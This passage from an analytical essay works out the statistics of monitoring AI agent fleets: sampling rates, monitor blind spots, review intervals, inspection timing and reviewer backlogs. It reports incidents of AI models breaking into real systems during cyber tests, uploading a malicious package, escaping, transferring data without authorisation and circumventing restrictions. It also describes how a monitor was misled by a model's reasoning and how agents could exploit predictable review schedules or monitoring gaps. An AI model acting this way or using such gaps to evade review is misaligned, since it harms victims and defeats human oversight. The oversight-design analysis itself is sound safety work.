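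Anthropic relies on similar reasoning in its case that its models are safe to use internally. In thezvi's summary, a model trying to cause a catastrophe by reversible means would have to think about it or try it many times, and monitoring would catch it at least once. thezvi doubts this, partly because the incriminating transcript would have to look different from the misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. An agent that uses a password it found might be preparing sabotage or just taking a shortcut. If it is preparing sabotage and the reviewer dismisses it as a shortcut, the pipeline has flagged the transcript but missed the sabotage, so the *s* that matters for this argument is lower than the monitor's test scores suggest.

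### When faults come in clusters

The formula assumes that catching or missing one bad transcript doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. But faults in AI fleets often cluster, because one bad instruction or broken test environment can affect every run that uses it. All seven runs in Anthropic's break-ins came from evaluations built by one partner, and four were runs of the same evaluation, attacking the same target.

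Clustering doesn't affect the calculation if the company samples each transcript separately. At a 0.2% sampling rate, a runaway job with 1,497 bad transcripts is as easy to catch as 1,497 jobs with one each. Reading whole jobs makes each transcript easier to understand, but if the company chooses 0.2% of jobs and reads every transcript in them, the runaway job has only a 0.2% chance of being selected. The perfect monitor's chance of catching anything then drops from 95% to 0.2%. When the company samples whole groups, such as jobs, the exponent in the formula is the number of affected groups, however many faults each one contains.

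Sampling whole jobs also makes estimates less precise. If each job has *m* transcripts and *ρ* measures how alike transcripts from the same job are (0 if no more alike than chance, 1 if identical), the variance of the estimate is about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if the same number of transcripts were drawn separately. With 100 transcripts per job and *ρ* = 0.2, this factor is 20.8, so reading 10,000 transcripts in whole jobs would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 480 transcripts drawn separately.

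A cluster may also lie entirely in traffic that nobody samples. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discusses misaligned actions that are rare overall but occur reliably in certain contexts, which also offer good opportunities for serious harm. It describes this combination as probably rare but possible. If such a context falls in traffic excluded from sampling, *r* is zero for every one of these faults, however high the average sampling rate is across the fleet.

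Shared blind spots are more serious, and separate draws don't fix them. If a monitor has a sensitivity of 80%, it could catch each bad transcript four times out of five, more or less at random, or it could detect four kinds of fault out of five and always miss the fifth. At a 25% sampling rate with 11 bad transcripts of one kind, the formula gives a 91% chance of catching at least one. If the blind spot applies to whole kinds of fault, the chance is 0.8 × (1 − 0.75^11), or about 77%, and it can't exceed 80% however many transcripts the fault affects.

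There is evidence that real monitors have blind spots of this sort. When Anthropic tested its newer offline monitors on the three main break-ins, they caught two. They missed the one by Claude Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harming nobody. The monitor might well have missed a hundred more transcripts with the same reasoning. A fleet is likely to produce such repetitions because instances of a model share weights.

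Clustering helps a company find more faults once a monitor has found one bad transcript. The company can then read everything else from the same job, user or test environment, where the chance of finding more is much higher. These extra transcripts are not randomly drawn, so including them would bias a simple estimate of how common faults are. The company has to keep their results separate from those of the random sample.

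### What a clean sample can prove

Most samples from a well-behaved fleet will contain no serious faults. The rule of three then puts an upper limit on the fault rate. If the fault rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random transcripts are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after *n* clean transcripts, the company can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*.

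Three thousand clean transcripts put the fault rate below one in a thousand, and three million put it below one in a million. If the monitor's sensitivity is *s*, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*ns*), where *n* is the number of clean transcripts. Supporting the one-in-a-million limit therefore takes six million transcripts if the monitor misses half of the faults.

OpenAI's report that no real conversation among tens of millions reached its highest severity level is a useful test of the rule. If we take 20 million as the minimum and treat those conversations as a fair sample of similar internal use in future, the rate of such cases would be below about one in 6.7 million, provided the monitor catches every case. If it catches only a tenth of them, the upper limit rises to about one in 670,000, and if it catches none, the result sets no limit.

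*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists limits of this kind from offline monitoring. It reports that the model circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (single outputs), and that clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers each occurred in under 0.0002%. Supporting the lower figure would take a random sample of 1.5 million completions, even if the monitor found no such cases. A fleet that produces ten million completions a day could stay just under 0.0002% and still transfer data without permission almost 20 times a day.

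The rule of three requires a random sample, so a company can't use it on transcripts it chose because they looked suspicious. If the company sampled different kinds of traffic at different rates, it has to apply the rule to each kind separately.

### Strata and weights

A stratum is a group of items with its own sampling rate, such as one row of Anthropic's table. Stratified sampling lets a company read a lot of its riskiest traffic and still learn something about the rest. To estimate the number of faults across the whole fleet, the company has to weight each fault it finds by one divided by the sampling rate. A fault found in a stratum sampled at 25% counts as 4, one found at 0.2% counts as 500, and one found at 0.02% counts as 5,000.

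Suppose a week of random draws at the full-context monitor's rates turned up 12 faults in the 25% stratum, one in the 0.2% stratum and none in the 0.02% stratum. A dashboard that added these counts would show 13 faults, nearly all in coding. The weighted estimate, which divides each count by its sampling rate, is 48 + 500 + 0 = 548 faults, and over 90% of it comes from a single transcript. That transcript is weak evidence, since a count of one is compatible with a true total anywhere from about 13 to 2,800 in its stratum. The total for the 0.02% stratum is even less certain. By the rule of three, it could contain up to about 15,000 faults even though the sample found none, which matches the detection table because the calculation is the same.

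Weighting also requires the company to know its sampling rates. Anthropic says its 0.02% sampling isn't consistent, so a fault found there may represent 5,000 faults or some quite different number. Transcripts that reach the full-context monitor because the output-only monitor flagged them need different weights from those selected at random. A company can avoid much of this trouble by recording why each transcript a monitor reads was selected and how likely it was to be selected.

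The same arithmetic applies when people check a monitor's judgments against their own. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of 1,000 deployed items, of which 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about 95 routine items, 3 borderline items and 2 defects. With only two defects, a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak instead suggests sampling 40 of each kind, from a pool large enough to supply them, and reweighting the results.

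Without reweighting, the balanced sample would be badly misleading. Suppose the monitor agrees with the human reviewers on all 40 routine items, 30 of the 40 borderline ones and 20 of the 40 defects. Its raw score is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Weighted by how common each kind of item is, its score is 0.95 × 100% + 0.03 × 75% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 98%. Both figures are correct, but you can't see from the 98% that the monitor misses half of the defects, so the company should check the score for each stratum before combining them.

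### Factory inspection

Factories have sampled from large numbers of similar items for a century. The international standard ISO 2859-1 covers inspection in which each item either passes or fails. A buyer and supplier agree on an acceptance quality limit, the worst average defect rate that the buyer will tolerate over a long series of batches. The standard's tables then give how many items to inspect and how many defects are enough to reject the batch.

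For a lot of 2,000 items with a limit of 1%, an inspector using normal inspection samples 125 items and accepts the lot if they contain no more than three defects. A lot with 1% defects has about a 96% chance of passing, while one with 4% has about a 26% chance. After bad results, the inspector switches to tightened inspection, which allows only two defects. The 4% lot's chance of passing then falls to about 12%, but more good lots are rejected too.

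The inspector tightens inspection when two out of five consecutive lots fail, and relaxes it when five in a row pass. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, the inspector stops accepting lots until the supplier has improved the process. Suppliers with a long good record can also qualify for a reduced level of inspection.

A fleet operator could treat one day's transcripts from one kind of traffic as a lot. A confirmed fault in the 0.2% stratum might raise its sampling rate to 25% until several weeks had passed without another. After the break-ins, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models until it had new safeguards in place, which resembled the standard's final step. The switching rule seems well worth borrowing because it commits the company in advance to checking more records when there is reason to.

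Much of the rest transfers badly to agents. The lowest limit in the standard's tables is 0.01%, or one defect in 10,000 items, which is sensible for screws but far too high for an agent that might steal data. Rejecting a lot is also different, because a factory can send back unused screws, but an agent's actions have already happened. The nearest equivalent is to read the whole lot and undo what can be undone.

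The standard is also designed for a reasonably steady process, in which past lots are a guide to the next one. A fleet changes abruptly when the company installs a new model or gives agents a new tool, and a good record under the old model is weak evidence about the new one. Returning to tightened sampling after every such change would be safer. Factory gauges are also usually reliable, whereas a monitor may miss a defect in a record it checks.

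The switch works poorly when faults are rare, because it depends on finding them in the sample. If a stratum produces ten bad transcripts a week and a perfect monitor reads 0.2% of it, the monitor has about a 2% chance of finding one in any given week, and the company would wait almost a year on average before tightening anything. Other evidence must also be able to trigger the switch, including complaints and accidents at other companies, such as the OpenAI escape that prompted Anthropic's review in July.

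### Tax audits and the limits of targeting

A tax authority has the same two aims as a fleet operator. It wants to find people who underpay and to know how much tax goes unpaid nationwide. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has traditionally used separate audits for each. It chooses most returns for audit because something about them suggests underpayment. Its National Research Program audits a stratified random sample to estimate the total, and the IRS also uses the results to improve its targeting.

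Targeting finds more underpayment per audit, but it shouldn't get the whole budget, because a targeting system learns from the cases that somebody has examined. If a new kind of fault doesn't resemble the old ones, it gets a low score, so nobody examines it, the system gets no examples to learn from, and the score stays low. Meanwhile the results look excellent, because the system keeps finding the kinds of fault it has already learned to detect.

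Suppose an AI fleet produces a million transcripts a day and a monitor can read 50,000. A risk score selects the 50,000 most suspicious, which contain 400 faults of familiar kinds. Another 500 faults of a new kind are scattered among the remaining 950,000. If the monitor reads only the selected transcripts, it finds up to 400 faults a day and never finds the new kind. Now suppose the company replaces the 5,000 least suspicious of the selected transcripts with 5,000 drawn at random from those the score didn't select. The monitor misses at most about 40 more familiar faults a day, and probably fewer, since the transcripts it drops are the least suspicious ones. If it can recognise the new fault, it has about a 93% chance of finding at least one example on the first day.

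*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration with the IRS, describes a way to select tax returns for audit that both finds unpaid tax and estimates its total. A model predicts how much each return understates the tax due, and the system groups returns by prediction. It draws more heavily from the groups with high predictions, but every return keeps some chance of selection. Weighting each result by one divided by that chance gives an unbiased estimate of the total. In tests on real IRS data, the method found about as much unpaid tax as the approaches it was compared with. This suggests that including some random selection needn't greatly reduce how much the audits find, although in an AI fleet the reduction would depend on how good the risk score was.

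Anthropic's internal design combines targeted and random sampling. It samples 25% of actions with a possible impact and, nominally, 0.02% of all traffic, though this random rate is very low. thezvi also reads the design as excluding steps with no tool calls, on the theory that they can't be dangerous, and objects that a model might use them to plan or to persuade the user.

Random selection isn't enough if the monitor checks only for known faults. According to thezvi, Anthropic's monitors check for deception and serious violations of what the user wanted, sabotage, weakened security, attempts to escape observation, and anything that contributes to the eight routes to catastrophe in its risk analysis. thezvi would add a category for anything the monitor can't explain. This seems right for the random part of the sample, which is meant to find problems missing from the list. The added category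 would also produce many false alarms, so a company might want to use it only there.

Some assumptions behind tax audits fit AI fleets fairly well. A random audit burdens an honest taxpayer, which limits how many an authority can justify, while randomly reading an internal transcript mainly takes computing time. Reading a customer's transcript is more like an audit, because it intrudes on someone. Tax audits can also take a year or more to produce results for training the targeting model, while a monitor and a reviewer might take hours.

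The assumption that an audit reveals the truth is less secure. Tax auditors miss some income too, but they can ask for receipts and bank records. A reviewer with a transcript may know exactly what an agent did but be unable to tell why. In that case, weighting gives a sound estimate of how often agents take an action, but not of how often they take it with a bad motive.

Taxpayers and AI models may both change their behaviour if they can predict who will be examined. Random sampling guards against this, except where a model can exploit the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring or the ways to turn it off, both of which Anthropic acknowledges.

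A company that wants to sample some records at random can work out how many from the smallest outbreak it wants to notice. The approximation above gives a sampling rate of about 3/(*ks*) for a 95% chance of catching at least one of *k* bad transcripts. If a new fault affects 500 transcripts a day and the monitor recognises half of such cases (*s* = 0.5), the company would have to read 1.2% of its traffic at random to have that chance of noticing the fault within a day. At a rate of 0.02%, the fault would have to affect about 30,000 transcripts a day for the company to have the same chance.

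## How often to review, and how long faults go unnoticed

To notice a new fault within a day, a company has to run its monitor every day as well as sample enough transcripts. Many checks happen less often. The same company might scan coding transcripts overnight, read test transcripts once a month, and confirm only before releasing a new model that its test machines can't reach the internet. The review interval is the time between checks of a system, and the detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery.

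Published review speeds tend to cover only the faults that monitors catch. For example, OpenAI's 30-minute figure for sending severe cases to human review excludes any cases its monitor missed, which could go unnoticed for months.

### Fixed and random timing

Suppose a company reviews a system every *T* days and each review finds any fault that has started since the last one. A fault that starts just after a review goes unnoticed for almost *T* days, while one that starts just before a review is found almost immediately. If faults are equally likely to start at any moment, all delays between zero and *T* are equally likely, so the mean delay is *T*/2 and the maximum is *T*.

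Suppose the company instead reviews at random times, still once every *T* days on average, so that the chance of a review today doesn't depend on when the last one took place. The mean delay is then *T*, twice as long as with a fixed schedule, and there is no maximum. The chance that a fault goes unnoticed for more than *t* days is e^(−*t*/*T*), so about 37% of faults go unnoticed for longer than *T* and 5% for longer than 3*T*.

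The mean delay doubles even though the number of reviews stays the same, because random timing makes some gaps between reviews long and others short. A long gap covers more time than a short one, so a fault is more likely to start in it. If *G* is the length of a gap, the mean delay is E[*G*²]/(2E[*G*]), which is smallest when all gaps are equal.

A compromise is to divide the calendar into periods of *T* days and review at one random moment in each. The table compares the three schedules for an average of one review every 10 days.

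| Schedule | Mean delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth day | 5 days | 10 days |
| One random moment in each 10-day period | 5.8 days | 20 days |
| Completely random | 10 days | No limit |

These figures assume that a review always finds the fault. If each review has an independent chance *s* of finding it, the mean delay is *T*(1/*s* − 1/2) with fixed timing and *T*/*s* with completely random timing. For *s* = 0.5 and *T* = 10 days, the mean delays are 15 and 20 days, and the delay no longer has a maximum even with fixed timing. If the reviewers are unable to recognize the fault, they won't find it however often they look.

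### The interval that costs least

More frequent reviews shorten the delay but cost more. Let *c* be the cost of one review, *λ* the average number of faults that start each day, and *h* the harm that each fault does per day until somebody finds it. A company that reviews every *T* days spends *c*/*T* a day on reviews. Each fault lasts *T*/2 days on average, so the faults cost *λhT*/2 a day. The total daily cost is

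*C*(*T*) = *c*/*T* + *λhT*/2.

At the minimum, the slope −*c*/*T*² + *λh*/2 is zero. Solving for *T* gives

*T*\* = √(2*c*/(*λh*)).

If a review costs $500, a fault starts on average once every 100 days (*λ* = 0.01), and each fault does $1,000 of harm a day, the best interval between reviews is √(1,000/10), or 10 days. The company then spends $50 a day on reviews and loses $50 a day to faults.

The company doesn't need precise figures to get close to this. Reviewing every 5 days or every 20 days would raise the total from $100 to $125 a day, so a guess at *λ* that is four times the true value adds only 25% to the cost. Because of the square root, a system with 100 times the expected harm needs reviewing only 10 times as often.

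If reviews happen at completely random times, the harm term becomes *λhT*, and the best average interval falls to about 7 days, at a total cost of $141 a day. Random timing costs 41% more in this example and brings no benefit, because the calculation includes nothing that responds to the schedule.

The formula is exact if the harms from simultaneous faults add up. If one fault already does all the possible damage, a second adds nothing, and the formula overstates the cost of waiting. The error is small when *λT* is small, as in the example, where it is 0.1. But if a fault starts every day on average, with the other figures unchanged, the formula gives an interval of one day, when the best interval is about 1.7 days. In that case, a review that cost more than $1,000 would never pay for itself, and the company would do better to repair the system or withdraw it.

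The formula also fails when harm doesn't build up at a steady rate. If an agent destroys a database in a minute, finding out sooner may help with the repair but can't prevent the loss. Other faults do more damage each day than the day before, as when an agent's bad code spreads into other projects. If total harm grows with the square of the delay, reviewing at completely random times leads to six times as much harm as reviewing equally often at fixed intervals, because a few faults go unnoticed for so long.

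If each review misses half of the faults, the best interval is shorter, about 5.8 days in the example. The best interval also changes with the fault rate. Machines wear out, which is a reason to inspect them more often as they age, and *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (1992) studies random checks whose frequency never falls. In an AI fleet, the best interval is shortest just after a change of model or tool.

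### Spacing reviews within one task

The same trade-off arises within a single long task when a person can review an agent's work only a few times. Luo and Ding (2026) conclude in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* that the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the task goes on. A reviewer who can look at an agent's report three times should look early and then leave the agent alone for longer.

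They assume that the person has a result in mind that the agent can't fully see. The agent understands it better after each review, but its expected error grows with every step it takes alone. Each review also takes more effort than the one before, because there is more work to read. If only the errors mattered, a review between two others at steps 0 and 12 should come at step 6. The extra reading is a reason to hold it earlier, perhaps at step 4, which leaves gaps of 4 and 8 steps. The same reasoning applies to every review except the last.

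Luo and Ding tested the principle on literature reviews and web pages, where the main danger is that the agent misunderstands what the person wants. Catching misconduct might require a different schedule. An agent that writes code for hours and then installs it on a live system does its riskiest work at the end, so a reviewer who looks mostly at the beginning could miss misconduct there.

### When unpredictable timing is better

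Random timing is useful when the people under review can adjust their behaviour to the schedule. In US nursing homes, for example, inspections are typically unannounced, but their timing often follows a predictable pattern. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that the homes made less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern, which suggests that the changes in effort affected care.

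*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out when a regulator should accept predictable inspections. In its model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but the firm can make high quality more likely by putting in effort that nobody else sees. Each inspection costs the regulator money and reveals the firm's current quality to the public. There are no fines, so the firm's reward for good work is a better reputation. The regulator commits to an inspection policy in advance and wants the cheapest one that keeps the firm working hard at all times, although it may also value the information for its own sake.

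If the regulator cares only about the firm's effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment. Suppose the threat of an inspection weakens at a rate of 10% for each day until the visit, and the firm works hard only while the expected threat is at least half that of an immediate visit. With fixed dates, the regulator has to inspect every 6.9 days to keep the firm from slackening straight after each visit. The firm then has more reason to work than it needs just before the next one. Random timing keeps the threat constant, so one inspection every 10 days on average is enough.

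If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are better, because it knows the firm's quality right after an inspection and a second visit the next day would reveal little. When both aims matter, Varas and colleagues find that the best policy may begin with a "holiday" without inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times.

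The best timing for inspections also depends on the type of work. Suppose a client cancels a contract if an inspection shows that the contractor has neglected the job. If the job is guarding a plant, neglect makes an accident more likely, and an accident would end the contract anyway. A distant inspection is then a weak deterrent, because the contract may end first, so the client should keep an inspection possible at any moment. If the job is inventing something, neglect delays the success that would complete the contract. The contractor can then expect to still be under contract on the inspection date, so fixed dates deter neglect at the lowest cost.

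If inspections sometimes miss neglect, the client has another reason to space them out, because a second inspection soon after the first will probably give the same result. Inspecting on fixed dates then becomes best for some guarding work too. Where neglect greatly increases the risk of an accident, the cheapest plan is to wait for a period after each inspection, then hold the next one at a random time.

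Keeping a test environment sealed is much like guarding a plant, and a vendor who knew the inspection date could wait until the day before to check the seals. If the only concern is an accidental fault, such as a forgotten network connection, inspections on fixed dates find it sooner than unpredictable ones, because the fault doesn't depend on the schedule. These models of deterrence also assume that the party under review has something to lose. A vendor can lose a contract, but it isn't clear what an AI agent would lose, or whether the prospect of losing it would affect the agent's behaviour. An agent might still exploit a schedule it found in a company document.

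Outside reviewers of AI developers face a similar choice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers reviews held at the developer's discretion, at regular intervals, after particular events or without notice. A predictable schedule gives a developer time to select documents or influence how its staff behave. The paper notes that unannounced visits are already standard in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene. It suggests combining approaches, with regular reviews as a baseline and extra ones after material changes in risk.

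A manager who picks dates by hand may fall into a pattern without noticing, so it helps to test formally whether the timing is random. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) gives an example with five inspectors and an average of one inspection every five days. The scheduling program rejects any plan in which the gaps between inspections at a site differ too much from those that a constant chance of inspection would produce.

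### Chicago's food inspections

Chicago's health department inspects thousands of food businesses a year and recorded over 3,000 failures in 2023. It tells each business its inspection window in advance, then visits exactly once during that window. This limits both the disruption to the business and the time it can go without an inspection.

*Restless Multi-armed Bandits under Frequency and Window Constraints for Public Service Inspections* (Mao and Perrault, 2025) presents a method for choosing inspection windows and the visits within them. The method estimates how likely each business is to slip from passing to failing, then prioritizes the visits that should do the most good. It also keeps businesses from working out the exact date of a visit from their window. It increased the time businesses spent in a passing state by up to 24% in simulations and 33% with the city's data.

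In their main example, each business has a two-month window at the same time every year. If the visit is equally likely to fall at any point in the window, the uncertainty provides some surprise and adds less than a day to a mean delay of about six months. But the business knows that nobody will come in the other ten months. A fleet operator could avoid this by making the windows cover the whole year, as in the middle row of the table above.

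Mao and Perrault also assume that an inspection always returns a business to a passing state. Reviewing an AI system improves it only if somebody fixes the faults found. Reordering inspections also has limits. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) compared several schedules for Chicago and found that changes in how soon critical violations came to light depended largely on whether a whole group of inspections took place earlier or later. If the number of inspections is fixed, doing one group earlier delays another. An AI company whose reviewers spend more of their time on its coding agents will take longer to find faults in its other systems, unless it hires more reviewers.

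### Reviews that start with a warning sign

A triggered review starts because of a warning sign, whatever the calendar says. A company could use a control chart, which tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. One common type uses an exponentially weighted average:

*z*ₜ = *wx*ₜ + (1 − *w*)*z*ₜ₋₁.

Here *x*ₜ is today's measurement, *z*ₜ₋₁ is yesterday's average, and *w* is the weight on the new measurement. With *w* = 0.2, today's measurement counts for 20% of the average, yesterday's for 16%, the previous day's for 12.8%, and so on.

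Suppose a monitor normally raises 20 flags a day, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and the daily counts are independent and roughly normally distributed. The average varies less than the daily counts, and its standard deviation settles at 4.5 × √(*w*/(2 − *w*)), or 1.5 flags. If the company sets the limit three of these standard deviations above 20, at 24.5, the average will exceed it on about one ordinary day in 740.

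If a fault then raises the daily count to 26, the average rises gradually and can be expected to cross the limit on the seventh day. Lowering the limit to 23 moves the expected crossing to the fourth day, but the average will then exceed the limit on one ordinary day in 44, starting a needless review each time. Averaging still works much better here than watching single days. A single-day limit three standard deviations above a normal day's count would be 33.5, and with a fault of this size the daily count would take three weeks on average to cross it.

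The system in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) uses the same kind of average, but raises an alarm when a new score is too far from it or when several scores form an unusual combination. In simulations of agents drifting from their goals, it detected the drift in 5.6 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits, and had fewer false alarms. Higher thresholds again meant fewer false alarms but longer delays.

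These results need independent confirmation. Shukla worked alone, and his figures are not all consistent. The system detects goal drift 6.7 seconds sooner than fixed limits do, but he gives the saving across all types of fault as 2.3 to 3.9 seconds. An alarm based on distance from a moving average may also miss a fault that grows slowly, because the average moves with it.

A simple rule for when to review can work well. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that, for a single component, two simple rules led to costs similar to those of elaborate inspection plans. One rule is to inspect at regular times, and the other is to inspect whenever the estimated chance of failure passes a fixed threshold. But the threshold rule requires a good estimate of the chance of failure, which engineers are more likely to have for a steel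 joint than a company is for a new AI agent.

Control charts detect changes, so they can miss a fault that has been there from the start. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's safety filters failed to run on contractors' conversations from the time the company first deployed models with those filters. A chart of that traffic would have had no normal period for comparison.

A company that relied only on triggers would also have little evidence about systems that seem safe. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) model an inspector facing a risk that switches between low and high without any visible sign, and who can learn about it only by monitoring. If the inspector monitors only when the immediate benefit justifies the cost, they stop as soon as the risk seems low and may then not notice when it rises. In the long run, this inspector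 does no better than one who ignores past data.

Evidence that a system is safe goes out of date. Suppose a safe system becomes risky at a rate of 1% a day and a risky one becomes safe at 4% a day. In the long run, the system is risky 20% of the time. Two weeks after a review has shown it to be safe, the chance that it is risky is already about 10%. In the model, the best policy is to keep monitoring at a reduced level when the risk seems low. This policy also deters offenders, unless they can see the same data as the inspector.

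### Anthropic's late discoveries

The break-ins during Anthropic's cyber tests show how long a fault can last when nothing triggers a review. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

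The oldest of these incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, although the search that found it took about a day. If Anthropic had run the same search every month, it would probably have found the April incident by the end of May. The actual delay depended on when a competitor found and published a similar problem.

A monthly search would still have come too late to prevent much of the harm. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded was public for only about an hour, and in that time 15 real systems installed and ran it. Only a check during the run could have stopped the upload. The runs behind the break-ins involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time for such a check. Earlier discovery would mainly have helped the victims change stolen passwords and repair their systems sooner. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July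 hadn't noticed anything before it contacted them.

Anthropic said that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have exposed the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet before the tests began, monitoring the logs in real time, or reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly. Anthropic has since found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but it built them after it knew about the incidents.

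Anthropic's first account described the review as proactive and pointed out that the victims hadn't detected the break-ins. But US Representative Greg Casar (2026) noted in a letter to the company that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply to his earlier questions suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whose job it was to review the network logs. He pointed out that OpenAI staff had seen unauthorised communication between models in late May and hadn't escalated it.

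Both descriptions of the timing are accurate. Anthropic looked before any victim complained, but only after a competitor's accident gave it a reason to. Casar's "ever" overstates the evidence, since Anthropic was reviewing a sample of its test transcripts and might eventually have drawn one of these transcripts. But the three months without a discovery suggest that sampling would have been a slow way to find them.

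After Casar wrote his letter, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that strengthens his case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January, and Anthropic found out only in August, between six and eight months later. The company widened its search to 481 million transcripts only after that. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then read.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the sweep a forensic exercise that almost no other developer could carry out. Smaller organisations may have to search fewer records, more often. A list of every test environment, with the date of its last review, would make it harder to overlook a whole set of transcripts.

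The known delays probably understate how long such faults last, because a fault that nobody has found yet has no recorded delay. An average of the delays in Anthropic's incidents, calculated before August, would have left out the January case, the longest of the four.

### What Article 72 requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, to monitor them after release. The provider must have a documented plan, and must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The monitoring has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The article sets no review interval, so each provider has to choose one and be able to justify it.

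An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products. Article 72 will probably have little practical effect before those dates, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

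The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins only when a company knows about one. A reporting deadline therefore doesn't limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. Article 72 could help by requiring providers to look for problems, though it probably wouldn't have covered Anthropic's break-ins, which happened in tests rather than in a high-risk system on the market.

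## How many cases one reviewer can handle

A company that samples more transcripts gets more flags, and someone has to decide what to do about each one. A careful reviewer may need 20 minutes to work out what the agent did and whether anyone had allowed it. If flags arrive faster than reviewers can read them, some go unread, and the faults behind them can last as long as if the monitor had missed them.

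### Cases, minutes and hours

A team's workload is the number of cases that arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose three reviewers each read cases for six hours a day, 20 days a month, or 360 hours in total. At 20 minutes a case, they can handle 1,080 cases a month.

If 1,200 flags arrive every month, the backlog grows by 120 a month. After a year it contains 1,440 cases, and if the reviewers take the oldest first, a new flag waits about 40 days. The backlog will keep growing until fewer flags arrive, each takes less time to review, or the company adds reviewer hours. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, mentions the danger of "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene".

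Waits become long well before a team reaches its capacity, because flags arrive irregularly and an idle hour in the morning doesn't help with a rush in the afternoon. Let *ρ* be the workload divided by the hours available, *m* the average time per case, and *c* the standard deviation of that time divided by its average. If there is one reviewer and flags arrive independently at random, the average wait before the reviewer opens a case is

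*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *m*.

The table gives the wait for 20-minute cases with *c* = 1.

| Workload as a share of hours available | Average wait, in working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 99% | 33 hours |

At six hours a day, the last figure is more than a working week. If a few cases take most of a day, so that *c* = 2, every wait in the table is two and a half times as long. Cases wait less when several reviewers share one queue at the same load, but the waits still grow without limit as *ρ* approaches 1.

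Flags from an AI fleet often come in clusters, which makes the waits longer. Suppose the three reviewers normally receive 900 flags a month, which leaves them time for another 180. Then a bad update makes every copy of an agent trip the same check, producing 2,000 extra flags overnight. Reading them one at a time would use up all the team's spare time for 11 months. It makes more sense to read a few dozen, confirm the cause and close the rest together. This would save over 600 hours, but it would also close any flags caused by an unrelated fault that tripped the same check.

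### When most flags are wrong

Reviewers can spend nearly all their time on false alarms even when the monitor is good, because bad transcripts are rare. Suppose a fleet produces 10 million transcripts a month, of which 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 90% of the bad ones and 0.1% of the good ones. Reviewers would then get 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If *π* is the share of transcripts that are bad, *s* the monitor's sensitivity and *f* its false-flag rate, then

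precision = *πs*/(*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Only 90 of the monitor's 10,090 flags, or 0.9%, are correct. Reading all of them at 20 minutes each takes about 3,360 hours, which is a month's work for 28 people. The monitor now raises one false flag for every 1,000 good transcripts. For half of its flags to be correct, it could raise only about one for every 111,000.

A second filter is usually easier to build than a monitor that accurate. Suppose the filter removes 95% of the false flags but also 10% of the correct ones.

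| | Monitor alone | Monitor and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90 | 81 |
| False flags | 10,000 | 500 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 13.9% |
| Reviewers needed | 28 | 1.6 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 81% |

The filter misses nine bad cases a month and saves the work of about 26 people, so catching each of those cases by removing the filter would take nearly three months of one reviewer's time. That might be reasonable for an attempt to steal the model's weights, but hardly for a deleted test file. A company can therefore filter lightly where the possible harm is severe and heavily elsewhere.

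The filter, like a monitor, could have a blind spot, and the 10% it loses might include every case of one kind. Planted test cases can help reveal this.

### Fifty transcripts a week

According to rud.is, the later stages of Anthropic's internal pipeline narrow the monitors' flags to about 50 transcripts a week, which researchers review manually. This figure covers the company's own AI use and may be out of date, because Anthropic has since widened its offline monitoring.

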